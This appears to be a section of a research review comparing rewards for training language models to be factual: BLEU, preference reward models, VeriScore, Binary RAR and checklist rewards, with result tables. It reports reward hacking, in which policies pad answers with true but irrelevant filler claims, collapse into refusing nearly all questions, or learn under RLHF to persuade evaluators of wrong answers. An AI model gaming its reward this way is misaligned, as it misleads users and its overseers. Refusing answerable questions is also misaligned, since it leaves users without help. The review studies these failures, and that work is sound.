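An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Song and colleagues asked people to check 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a precision of 50% doesn't mean that half the claims are wrong.

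### The three versions compared

The first three columns of figures are percentages. The last two are averages per answer.

| Questions | Training | F1@K | Precision | Recall | Tokens | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | BLEU | 60.5 | 63.9 | 64.0 | 125 | 6.7 |
| | Reward model | 60.7 | 56.0 | 73.6 | 234 | 9.2 |
| | SFT | 45.0 | 57.2 | 44.3 | 87 | 4.2 |
| LongFact | BLEU | 89.0 | 84.9 | 94.2 | 583 | 49.6 |
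| | Reward model | 87.0 | 81.6 | 93.8 | 478 | 43.6 |
| | SFT | 81.6 | 82.6 | 85.0 | 505 | 42.4 |
| AskHistorians | BLEU | 54.2 | 49.4 | 64.8 | 454 | 30.1 |
| | Reward model | 50.5 | 45.0 | 61.2 | 437 | 29.6 |
| | SFT | 51.4 | 48.4 | 60.8 | 441 | 28.8 |

The BLEU-trained model has the highest precision on all three sets and the highest F1@K on LongFact and AskHistorians. On FreshQA, its precision is 7.9 points higher than that of the model trained on the reward model, but their F1@K scores are level. The reward-model version wrote almost twice as much there, and its extra claims raised its recall enough to make up for its lower precision. A rough estimate from multiplying the averages is that it made about 2.5 more claims per answer but only about 0.9 more supported ones, so roughly a third of the extra claims had support.

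Song and colleagues warn that F1@K favours longer answers and penalises short, direct ones on datasets such as FreshQA. A correct reply that makes a single claim has a recall of 0.25 there and scores only 0.40. The SFT model scored low on FreshQA mostly because it made far fewer claims than the reward-model version, even though its precision was slightly higher.

Length may affect precision too. Song and colleagues cite earlier research that found that facts late in a long answer tend to be less accurate. Length could account for some of the gap on FreshQA, but not the gap on LongFact, where the BLEU-trained model wrote 22% more than the reward-model version and still had higher precision.

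The SFT model also had higher precision than the reward-model version on every set, by 1.0 to 3.4 points. SFT and BLEU training both use reference answers, so the references may matter more than counting n-grams. Chang and colleagues also trained a policy on BERTScore, which uses references too, but they don't report its factuality scores. Those scores would help to separate these explanations.

The measurements also include no scores for Qwen2.5-7B before this training. BLEU training may have made the model more accurate, or it may only have lowered its accuracy less than the alternatives did.

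The LongFact scores also look too high to measure knowledge. When Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 50 LongFact prompts, it scored 86.7, slightly below both GRPO-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts weren't all the same, but it is hard to believe that a model with 7 billion parameters has more knowledge than GPT-4o. Scores this high probably depend at least as much on how many safe claims a model makes as on its knowledge.

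### A wrong answer with a good score

One of the paper's examples shows how a wrong answer can do well. The question, from FreshQA, was "How old is the world's oldest verified living person?" All three versions of Qwen named Kane Tanaka, a Japanese woman who was born on 2 January 1903 and died in April 2022, and each gave a different wrong birthday. The SFT and reward-model versions said she was 120. The BLEU-trained version gave no age, but said she was born on 2 July 1903 and was still alive in October 2023.

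VeriScore extracted 19 claims from the BLEU-trained model's answer and counted more than two thirds of them as supported. It rejected the birthday and the claim that she was still alive. But it accepted that she had lived through the First World War, that she had seen social changes, and that the title of oldest person can pass to someone else. These are *filler claims*, true statements that raise a factuality score without helping to answer the question. One sentence about the two world wars and the Great Depression produced seven of the 19 claims, because the extractor listed each event twice and added a general claim about historical events.

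The answer has at least 13 supported claims out of 19, which gives it full recall and an F1@K of at least 0.81. The SFT model's answer has three supported claims out of seven and scores 0.55. A reply that gave only the right person's age would score 0.40.

VeriScore's checking was also unreliable. It rejected the claim that Tanaka was alive in October 2023 but accepted that Guinness World Records recognised her as the oldest living person at that time. The first five claims in the list concern who she was, when she was born and whether she still held the title. Only one, that she was a Japanese woman, is true, but VeriScore accepted three. In the reward-model version's answer, VeriScore rejected the correct claim that she was born in 1903. It also gave opposite verdicts on two claims that she was the oldest living person in October 2023.

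Chang and colleagues ran VeriScore with two small open models that Song and colleagues had trained for it. In Song and colleagues' tests, the model that checks claims had an F1 score of 0.84 against human verdicts. A stronger checker might avoid some of its mistakes. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for instance, runs VeriScore with GPT-5.

A single example can't show how often filler raises the BLEU-trained model's scores. The answer from the model trained with a reward model also contained filler, such as the claim that Guinness World Records keeps records of the oldest living people. Neither model was trained on VeriScore, so neither was rewarded for adding filler to raise that score, as a model trained directly on such a score would be.

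In another example, the BLEU-trained model did better. When asked how many Chinese paddlefish are left in the wild, it said the species is extinct and there are none. The SFT model called the species "critically endangered" and "functionally extinct" without giving a number. VeriScore gives no special credit for answering the question, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a high score doesn't necessarily mean the answer is correct.

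### How much could be chance?

Chang and colleagues say that BLEU training produces "more factually grounded" answers than the other methods. They give one score for each model on each set, without margins of error, and do not report any human check of the claims.

A model's lead could be due to chance if the gap between the two models varies widely from question to question. On LongFact, the BLEU-trained model leads the reward-model version by 2.0 points of F1@K over 100 prompts. That lead would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if the standard deviation of the gap were below about 10 points. For the 3.7-point lead on AskHistorians, the limit is about 19. The paper doesn't report these standard deviations, but values near or above the limits are plausible, especially on AskHistorians, where average scores are close to 50.

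The precision gap on FreshQA is much harder to explain by the choice of questions. With 200 questions and a lead of 7.9 points, the standard deviation could be as high as 57 points and the lead would still pass the test. The best statistical evidence for BLEU therefore comes from FreshQA, where the headline scores were tied.

These limits account only for the choice of questions. Training another copy of Qwen with a different random seed could produce a model that behaves differently, for example by writing longer answers or adding more detail. Such a difference would affect all three sets at once, so leading on all three is weaker evidence than leading in three independent experiments.

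Higher precision could also reflect the style of the claims. When Song and colleagues examined 80 claims, the supported ones resembled encyclopedia entries and closely matched the search excerpts in wording or meaning. The unsupported ones often made connections that no excerpt stated directly. BLEU favours common phrases, and web pages probably share many of them. A policy trained on BLEU might therefore make claims that are easier to find on the web, whether or not it makes fewer false ones. Nobody has tested this, but checking a sample of each model's unsupported claims by hand would be one way to do it.

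### Can a reward model recognise a false answer?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models recognise accurate answers, using 475 questions from real users. Each question came with four answers, only one of them accurate, and the reward model had to give that answer the highest score. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some of the systems below are language models used as judges.

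| System | Accurate answer chosen |
|---|---|
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters (judge) | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 82.7% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 27 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Reward, original version, 8 billion parameters | 69.9% |

Chang and colleagues used the 27-billion-parameter model from this table in their Chatbot Arena test. For training, they used the v0.2 update of the 8-billion-parameter model in the last row, which isn't among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list. If the update performs like the original, it gives one of three false answers the highest score about 30% of the time.

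It may do worse during GRPO training, where the policy makes all the errors without being told to. For more than half of the questions, the false answers came from models that Malik and colleagues had told to insert subtle errors. Reward models detected these more easily than errors that models had made on their own.

Language models also supplied the labels. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of questions on which the two models disagreed. But two language models can agree and both be wrong. Gehrmann asked several of them whether news articles supported 7,793 summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 89% of the time, while the human raters in the original study had agreed 73% of the time. None of the language models' judgements correlated with the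 human judgements above 0.50, compared with 0.59 for an older network trained for this task.

### One weak reward model, or a weakness of all of them?

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models, and their results suggest a more specific reason for the accuracy gap. They started from the same language models and trained them on either the Skywork collection of 80,000 preferences or the Tülu collection of 270,000, in which GPT-4o had chosen the better answer. The table shows the best reward model for each combination of language model and collection. "Focus" is the share of questions on which the reward model preferred an answer that addressed the question over three that strayed from it.

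| Starting model | Factuality, Tülu data | Factuality, Skywork data | Focus, Tülu data | Focus, Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75.4% | 62.5% | 76.2% | 92.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 74.3% | 62.9% | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.1% | 60.6% | 76.0% | 83.4% |

Skywork data made reward models better at recognising answers that stay on topic and worse at recognising accurate ones. Chang and colleagues trained with a Skywork reward model, which may well share this weakness. If so, their comparison is only weak evidence about BLEU versus preference rewards in general, because a reward model trained on other data might have closed the gap in precision.

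The reward model may also have been a poor match for the policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The average usually rose to about 60 with reward models that were built from the Tülu family and trained on preferences that included Tülu data, unless the reward model was very poor. Three reward models built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4, although they had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17. Two built from Tülu but trained only on Skywork data raised it to 57.0 and 58.5.

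Chang and colleagues' main experiment had both kinds of mismatch, because they trained Qwen on Tülu prompts with a Skywork reward model built on Llama. Mismatch can't fully explain BLEU's results, though. When they trained a Llama policy instead, training with BLEU still led to slightly higher scores on the instruction-following benchmarks than training with the reward model. They didn't measure factuality in the Llama experiment.

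A reward model that is better at spotting errors may not train a more accurate policy. In the PPO experiments, well-matched reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from about 50 to 69 produced policies of almost the same quality. In best-of-N selection with 16 answers, however, the reward model's factuality score was a good predictor of how well the selected answers did on other benchmarks.

### When people approve of wrong answers

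Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had already found in *FLAME* that the usual SFT followed by reinforcement learning didn't make language models more accurate and often made them state more falsehoods. Like Gekhman and colleagues, they found that training on new or unfamiliar facts can encourage a model to invent things. When they changed both stages to account for factuality, the models gave more accurate answers and still followed instructions. Preference training can therefore improve accuracy when the preferences favor accurate answers.

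*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested rewards for correctness itself. In one experiment, a model earned a reward only for correct answers to questions. In another, it earned a reward only for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose in both experiments, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the model had no incentive to explain its answers well, and evaluators often said they were unsure whether an answer was right.

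The paper concludes that the usual learned reward had taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong, and that rewarding correctness had fewer side effects. This shows that accuracy can improve without people liking the answers more. It doesn't show that BLEU training improves accuracy, because BLEU is a much cruder reward than a check for correctness. The human comparison of the BLEU-trained and reward-model versions of Qwen measured only preference, so it doesn't show which version was more accurate.

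## Do rewards that check facts do better?

BLEU can favour a true answer only indirectly, through the wording of a reference, and preference reward models can do so only through the choices of human voters. Several teams have instead rewarded language models for claims that pass a check against documents. In those teams' own tests, these rewards often cut false claims by far more than the margin by which BLEU beat a reward model. But models can learn to exploit these rewards too, and a team that repeated five such experiments could not fully reproduce the results of any.

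### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper they first released in August 2025, put VeriScore inside the reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, using a variant of GRPO. If an answer makes T claims and web search results support F of them, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

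W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the starting model's answer to the same prompt, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ weight the second and third terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. Plain precision gives one safe statement the same perfect score as fifty true ones, so a policy can raise its score by saying very little. The second term therefore rewards detail, on a logarithmic scale so that each further claim adds less. This term can be gamed too, because true statements about something else also count as detail. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It said he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. The third term is meant to discourage such answers.

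Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested combinations of the reward terms on six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
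| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't make the answers less detailed, although the argument for the second term implies that it would. A likely reason is the 1 in the denominator. An answer with one true claim and no false ones scores 0.5, while one with fifty true claims and no false ones scores 0.98, so the "precision" term already rewards detail. The paper's main model doesn't use the separate detail term.

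The relevance term mattered more than the detail term. Without the relevance term, precision rose by about 25 to 30 points, but GPT-4o judged the answers worse than those the model had written before training. If GPT-4o's judgments track quality, this is the pattern of reward hacking. With the relevance term but no detail term, precision still rose by 23 points, and the win rate against the earlier answers stayed above 50%.

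The precision figures come from VeriScore, the same kind of measure that supplied the reward, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models to extract and check claims in the final test. They did not have people check the answers because of the cost.

### All-or-nothing credit

In October 2025, Chen, Asai and colleagues proposed a simpler reward, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. A program retrieves passages related to the answer, and a language model looks for contradictions between the answer and the passages. The answer earns 1 if the model finds none and 0 if it finds any.

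With this rule, true but irrelevant statements can't make up for a false one. But the rule favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 60% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always gets the full reward. Only the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point, stops the policy from refusing everything. In one test with a weak penalty, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

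Chen, Asai and colleagues compared Binary RAR with two other rewards. One was VeriScore, and the other was an LLM judge that rated overall quality from 0 to 10. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a model that had already completed its developer's full training:

| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
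| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| LLM judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The skill tests cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming. One of them, AlpacaEval, uses a language model to compare answers to open-ended requests.

Of the rewards here, the LLM judge is the most similar to a preference reward model, and training on it made long answers less accurate. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected a factual error in one sample answer, the judge raised the answer's score by only 0.1. Training on either fact-checking reward reduced the share of unsupported claims by more than 20 percentage points, but training on VeriScore also lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. The VeriScore-trained model had started to write vague, safe statements and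 true but irrelevant ones.

This comparison may make VeriScore look worse than it is. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it as a reward for the share of correct claims and don't mention the kind of relevance term that had kept answer quality up in the earlier paper. They also stopped training when a policy dropped by more than 10% on any skill test, yet the VeriScore policy in the table had lost 23% on AlpacaEval.

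Much of the gain on short questions came from refusals. After Binary RAR training, the model declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set about little-known subjects, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When the prompt told it to guess, it did about as well as before training, so it hadn't lost knowledge. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were wrong or unsupported.

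Scoring answers 0 or 1 isn't enough by itself. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried giving full credit whenever VeriScore's precision passed 50%, and the quality of the answers still fell. With such a threshold, a model can again earn credit by padding. An answer with 4 supported claims out of 10 fails, but adding three obvious truths makes it 7 out of 13, which passes.

Binary RAR can miss errors too, because it doesn't penalize a false claim if the retrieved passages don't mention the subject. To make relevant passages more likely, the researchers searched the web in advance using a stored answer to each training prompt. The reward therefore still depends on a reference, which determines the documents available to the checker.

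*Only Say What You Know*, a later paper by other researchers, found much less difference between the two rewards. It includes both as baselines for a new method and reports VeriScore's F1, which combines precision with coverage, over five sets of questions.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
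| Binary RAR | 59.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |

Neither reward clearly helped the two smaller Qwen models, and the two rewards never differed by more than a point. Using F1 can't easily explain this. If Binary RAR training had again removed mostly wrong claims from Qwen3-8B's biographies, F1 should have risen sharply, but it rose only from 39.9 to 40.1. The two teams may have trained the models differently, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

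### Five methods, run again

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reports the first independent attempt to reproduce five methods of training for factuality. Two of them, FLAME and FactAlign, learn from scored answers that researchers collect in advance. The other three use reinforcement learning on new answers that the model generates during training. For each method, the team first tried to repeat the original experiment.

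| Method | What training rewards | Result of the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Supported claims; following instructions | Accuracy gain of 2.6 points (5.6 published); answers less helpful than claimed |
| FactAlign | Supported claims, scored by answer and by sentence | Released model gained 2.7 points; retrained model lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, refusals, accurate reasoning | Published gain appeared, but the model refused 93% of questions |
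| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Precision and relevance | Precision on biographies up 1.1 points (21.2 published) |
| FAITH | Correct short answers, adjusted for what the model seems to know | Gain of 0.3 points (1.2 published for the same stages) |

In the KnowRL result, the model's accuracy score nearly tripled after training even though it got fewer questions right, because the score leaves out refused questions. On 500 questions, the untrained model attempted roughly 450 and got 9 right, or 2.0%. The trained model attempted only 35 and got 2 right, or 5.7%.

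Some of the failures are weak evidence about the original methods. When Amatya and colleagues repeated Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiment, they trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. They acknowledge that this tests a tenth of the training budget, not the method. They also retrained FactAlign without part of its original training data.

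The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models the same way. None was clearly better than the original model. Only two gains were significant. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method raised F1 on biographies by 1.7 points after irrelevant claims were removed, and FAITH raised precision by cutting the average biography from 274 words to 3. Training on short answers caused this collapse in length, which the detail term was meant to prevent. The team trained each method only once, and often for less time than its designers had, so full training may produce larger gains.

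### Filler as an exploit

Once VeriScore is part of training, a model can earn reward by making filler claims, which are true but unhelpful. Such claims had raised the BLEU-trained model's VeriScore in the Kane Tanaka example. Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil and named three famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term and zero for relevance.

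The formula rewards adding true but irrelevant statements. Suppose an answer makes 10 claims and search results support 4 of them. The precision term is 4/11, or 0.36. Adding ten true statements about something else raises it to 14/21, or 0.67, even though the answer still contains all six unsupported claims. The relevance term is worth at most 0.1, so the policy still gains about 0.2 if it loses that term entirely.

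Amatya and colleagues found that the average reward on biographies rose with the number of filler claims. For every method that gave long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained filler. Removing claims that a language model labelled irrelevant lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more varied questions. The true drops may be smaller, because when two of the authors checked a sample by hand, they confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels on which they agreed with each other.

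Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, but their run doesn't show that training made the problem worse. Training with this reward lowered the average number of filler claims per biography from about 1.4 to about 1.1, while the average on the varied questions rose from 4.0 to 4.4. The run was short and the reward barely rose, so the policy had hardly begun to exploit it. The better evidence comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' longer runs without the relevance term. As more claims passed the check in those runs, GPT-4o judged that readers would probably react worse.

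BLEU is much less open to this exploit. Facts about garden design would match few words in a biography of Suarez, so they would lower BLEU's precision. For the same reason, BLEU penalises a true and useful fact that is missing from the reference, even though a claim checker would accept it.

A claim checker also makes mistakes that affect the reward. In the hand-checked sample, people agreed with 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A policy trained on VeriScore would sometimes lose reward for true claims, especially those hard to find online. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search results with the subject's Wikipedia article, precision on biographies fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and their ranking changed.

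### A checklist made from the model's own knowledge

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, did the searching before training rather than during it. For each prompt, a pretrained model writes eight answers. A program extracts their claims and checks them against Wikipedia. It then removes duplicates and minor points from the supported claims and turns the rest into a checklist. The team also used the supported and refuted claims to train a small network that estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

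During training, a language model marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the policy's answer, contradicted by it or missing. The main reward combines three scores:

recall = consistent / all items

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

truthfulness = the small network's average score over every claim in the answer

The weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Smaller terms reward good format, reward general quality as scored by a preference reward model, and discourage excessive length.

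A checklist is a kind of reference, but it avoids two of BLEU's problems. A wrong date counts as a contradiction instead of a small mismatch in wording. The checklist's facts also come from what the model could already generate, so the reward doesn't push a small model to sound as knowledgeable as a large one.

The scores need to be used together. Li, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different weights on the scores, then measured FActScore, an older measure of the share of supported claims, and recall on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The win rates compare each trained model with the starting model on Factory, a set of difficult questions.

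| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.8% | 81.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| Both, as above | 61.2% | 68.1% | 65.5% |
| FActScore as the reward | 54.8% | 53.2% | 35.9% |

Training on truthfulness alone gave the most accurate claims but the worst answers. Training on the checklist alone improved coverage but barely improved accuracy. Combining the two raised FActScore by 14 points without losing coverage, and beat a policy trained directly on FActScore by 6 points on that measure. Because the checklist includes only facts mentioned in at least one of the eight answers, this method can only make a model more reliable at stating facts it can already produce.

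### What checking costs

Li, Wang and colleagues also timed the rewards on 50 answers.

| Reward | Seconds per answer, one step at a time | Seconds per answer, in parallel | Web searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 198 | 10.6 | 52 |
| VeriScore | 235 | 10.9 | 33 |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 57 | 2.0 | 0 |

Chang and colleagues computed BLEU in about 0.005 seconds per answer during training. Even when run in parallel, the checklist reward is about 400 times slower and VeriScore about 2,000 times slower, although the two teams used different hardware. The checklist method also needs about 20 hours of preparation, which developers can reuse in later runs.

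Parallel checking saves time by using more machines. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut VeriScore's checking time from two minutes per answer to under five seconds, but the language models doing the checking used 32 high-end GPUs, as many as the training itself. Binary RAR compares the whole answer with the retrieved passages at once instead of splitting it into claims. In Chen, Asai and colleagues' tests, it was two to four times faster than VeriScore.

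*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report on a medical language model from the Chinese developer Baichuan, describes another way to reduce the work of checking claims. Different answers to the same medical question tend to repeat the same claims, so the system stores every verdict and reuses it when an identical or similar claim appears. As the store grew, the share of claims it covered rose from below 40% to around 80%, and the number of searches fell by about 85%. But two claims that differ only in a drug's dosage can be similar enough for the system to give them the same verdict.

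### Judges that read the reference

A language model can also read the question, the reference and the policy's answer, and judge whether the two answers agree. Unlike BLEU, such a judge can accept a paraphrase of the reference and reject a near-copy with the wrong year. It is cheaper than checking answers by web search, but if the reference is wrong, it can reward answers that repeat the mistake.

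KnowRL uses this kind of judge for short questions with a stored correct answer. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and a refusal earns 1. A model with probability p of being right averages 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points by answering, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below 2/3. This could teach a model to be suitably cautious. But a small model rarely has a two-thirds chance of getting a hard question right, so its best policy is to refuse nearly all hard questions.

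Amatya and colleagues saw this happen in four of their runs, which either used the learning rate in the released code or skipped an initial round of SFT. In those runs, the policy ended up refusing about 97% to 100% of questions. With the same reward, but with the initial SFT and the lower learning rate given in the paper, refusals stayed near 0.2%.

The judge's accuracy on short questions didn't extend to long answers either. After KnowRL training on the common starting model, precision on biographies fell from 35% to 28%. A biography has no single correct answer to compare against, so the judge's verdict gives little guidance. The checklist used by Li, Wang and colleagues is one way to adapt this kind of judge to long answers, because it replaces one overall verdict with many small ones.

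Baichuan's developers have the judge mark each response against written criteria, weighted from −10 to 10, instead of a reference answer. When they trained the previous version of the model, they found that once it met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to gain more points, which raised the risk of false claims. For *Baichuan-M3* they added a separate fact checker, which searches authoritative medical sources and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. They argue that a single reward model can encourage fluent falsehoods because it doesn't separate good form from accuracy.

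### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains the same model with BLEU, a preference reward model and a claim-checking reward. Chang and colleagues compared the first two and used VeriScore only to grade the results. Chen, Asai and colleagues compared two fact-checking rewards with an LLM-judge reward but didn't include BLEU.

Comparing the separate results isn't a safe substitute. Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore to test Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on biographies before any further training, and so did Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. One team measured a precision of 35.8% and the other 25.9%. That difference of about ten points is larger than BLEU's lead over the reward model on any of Chang and colleagues' three question sets.
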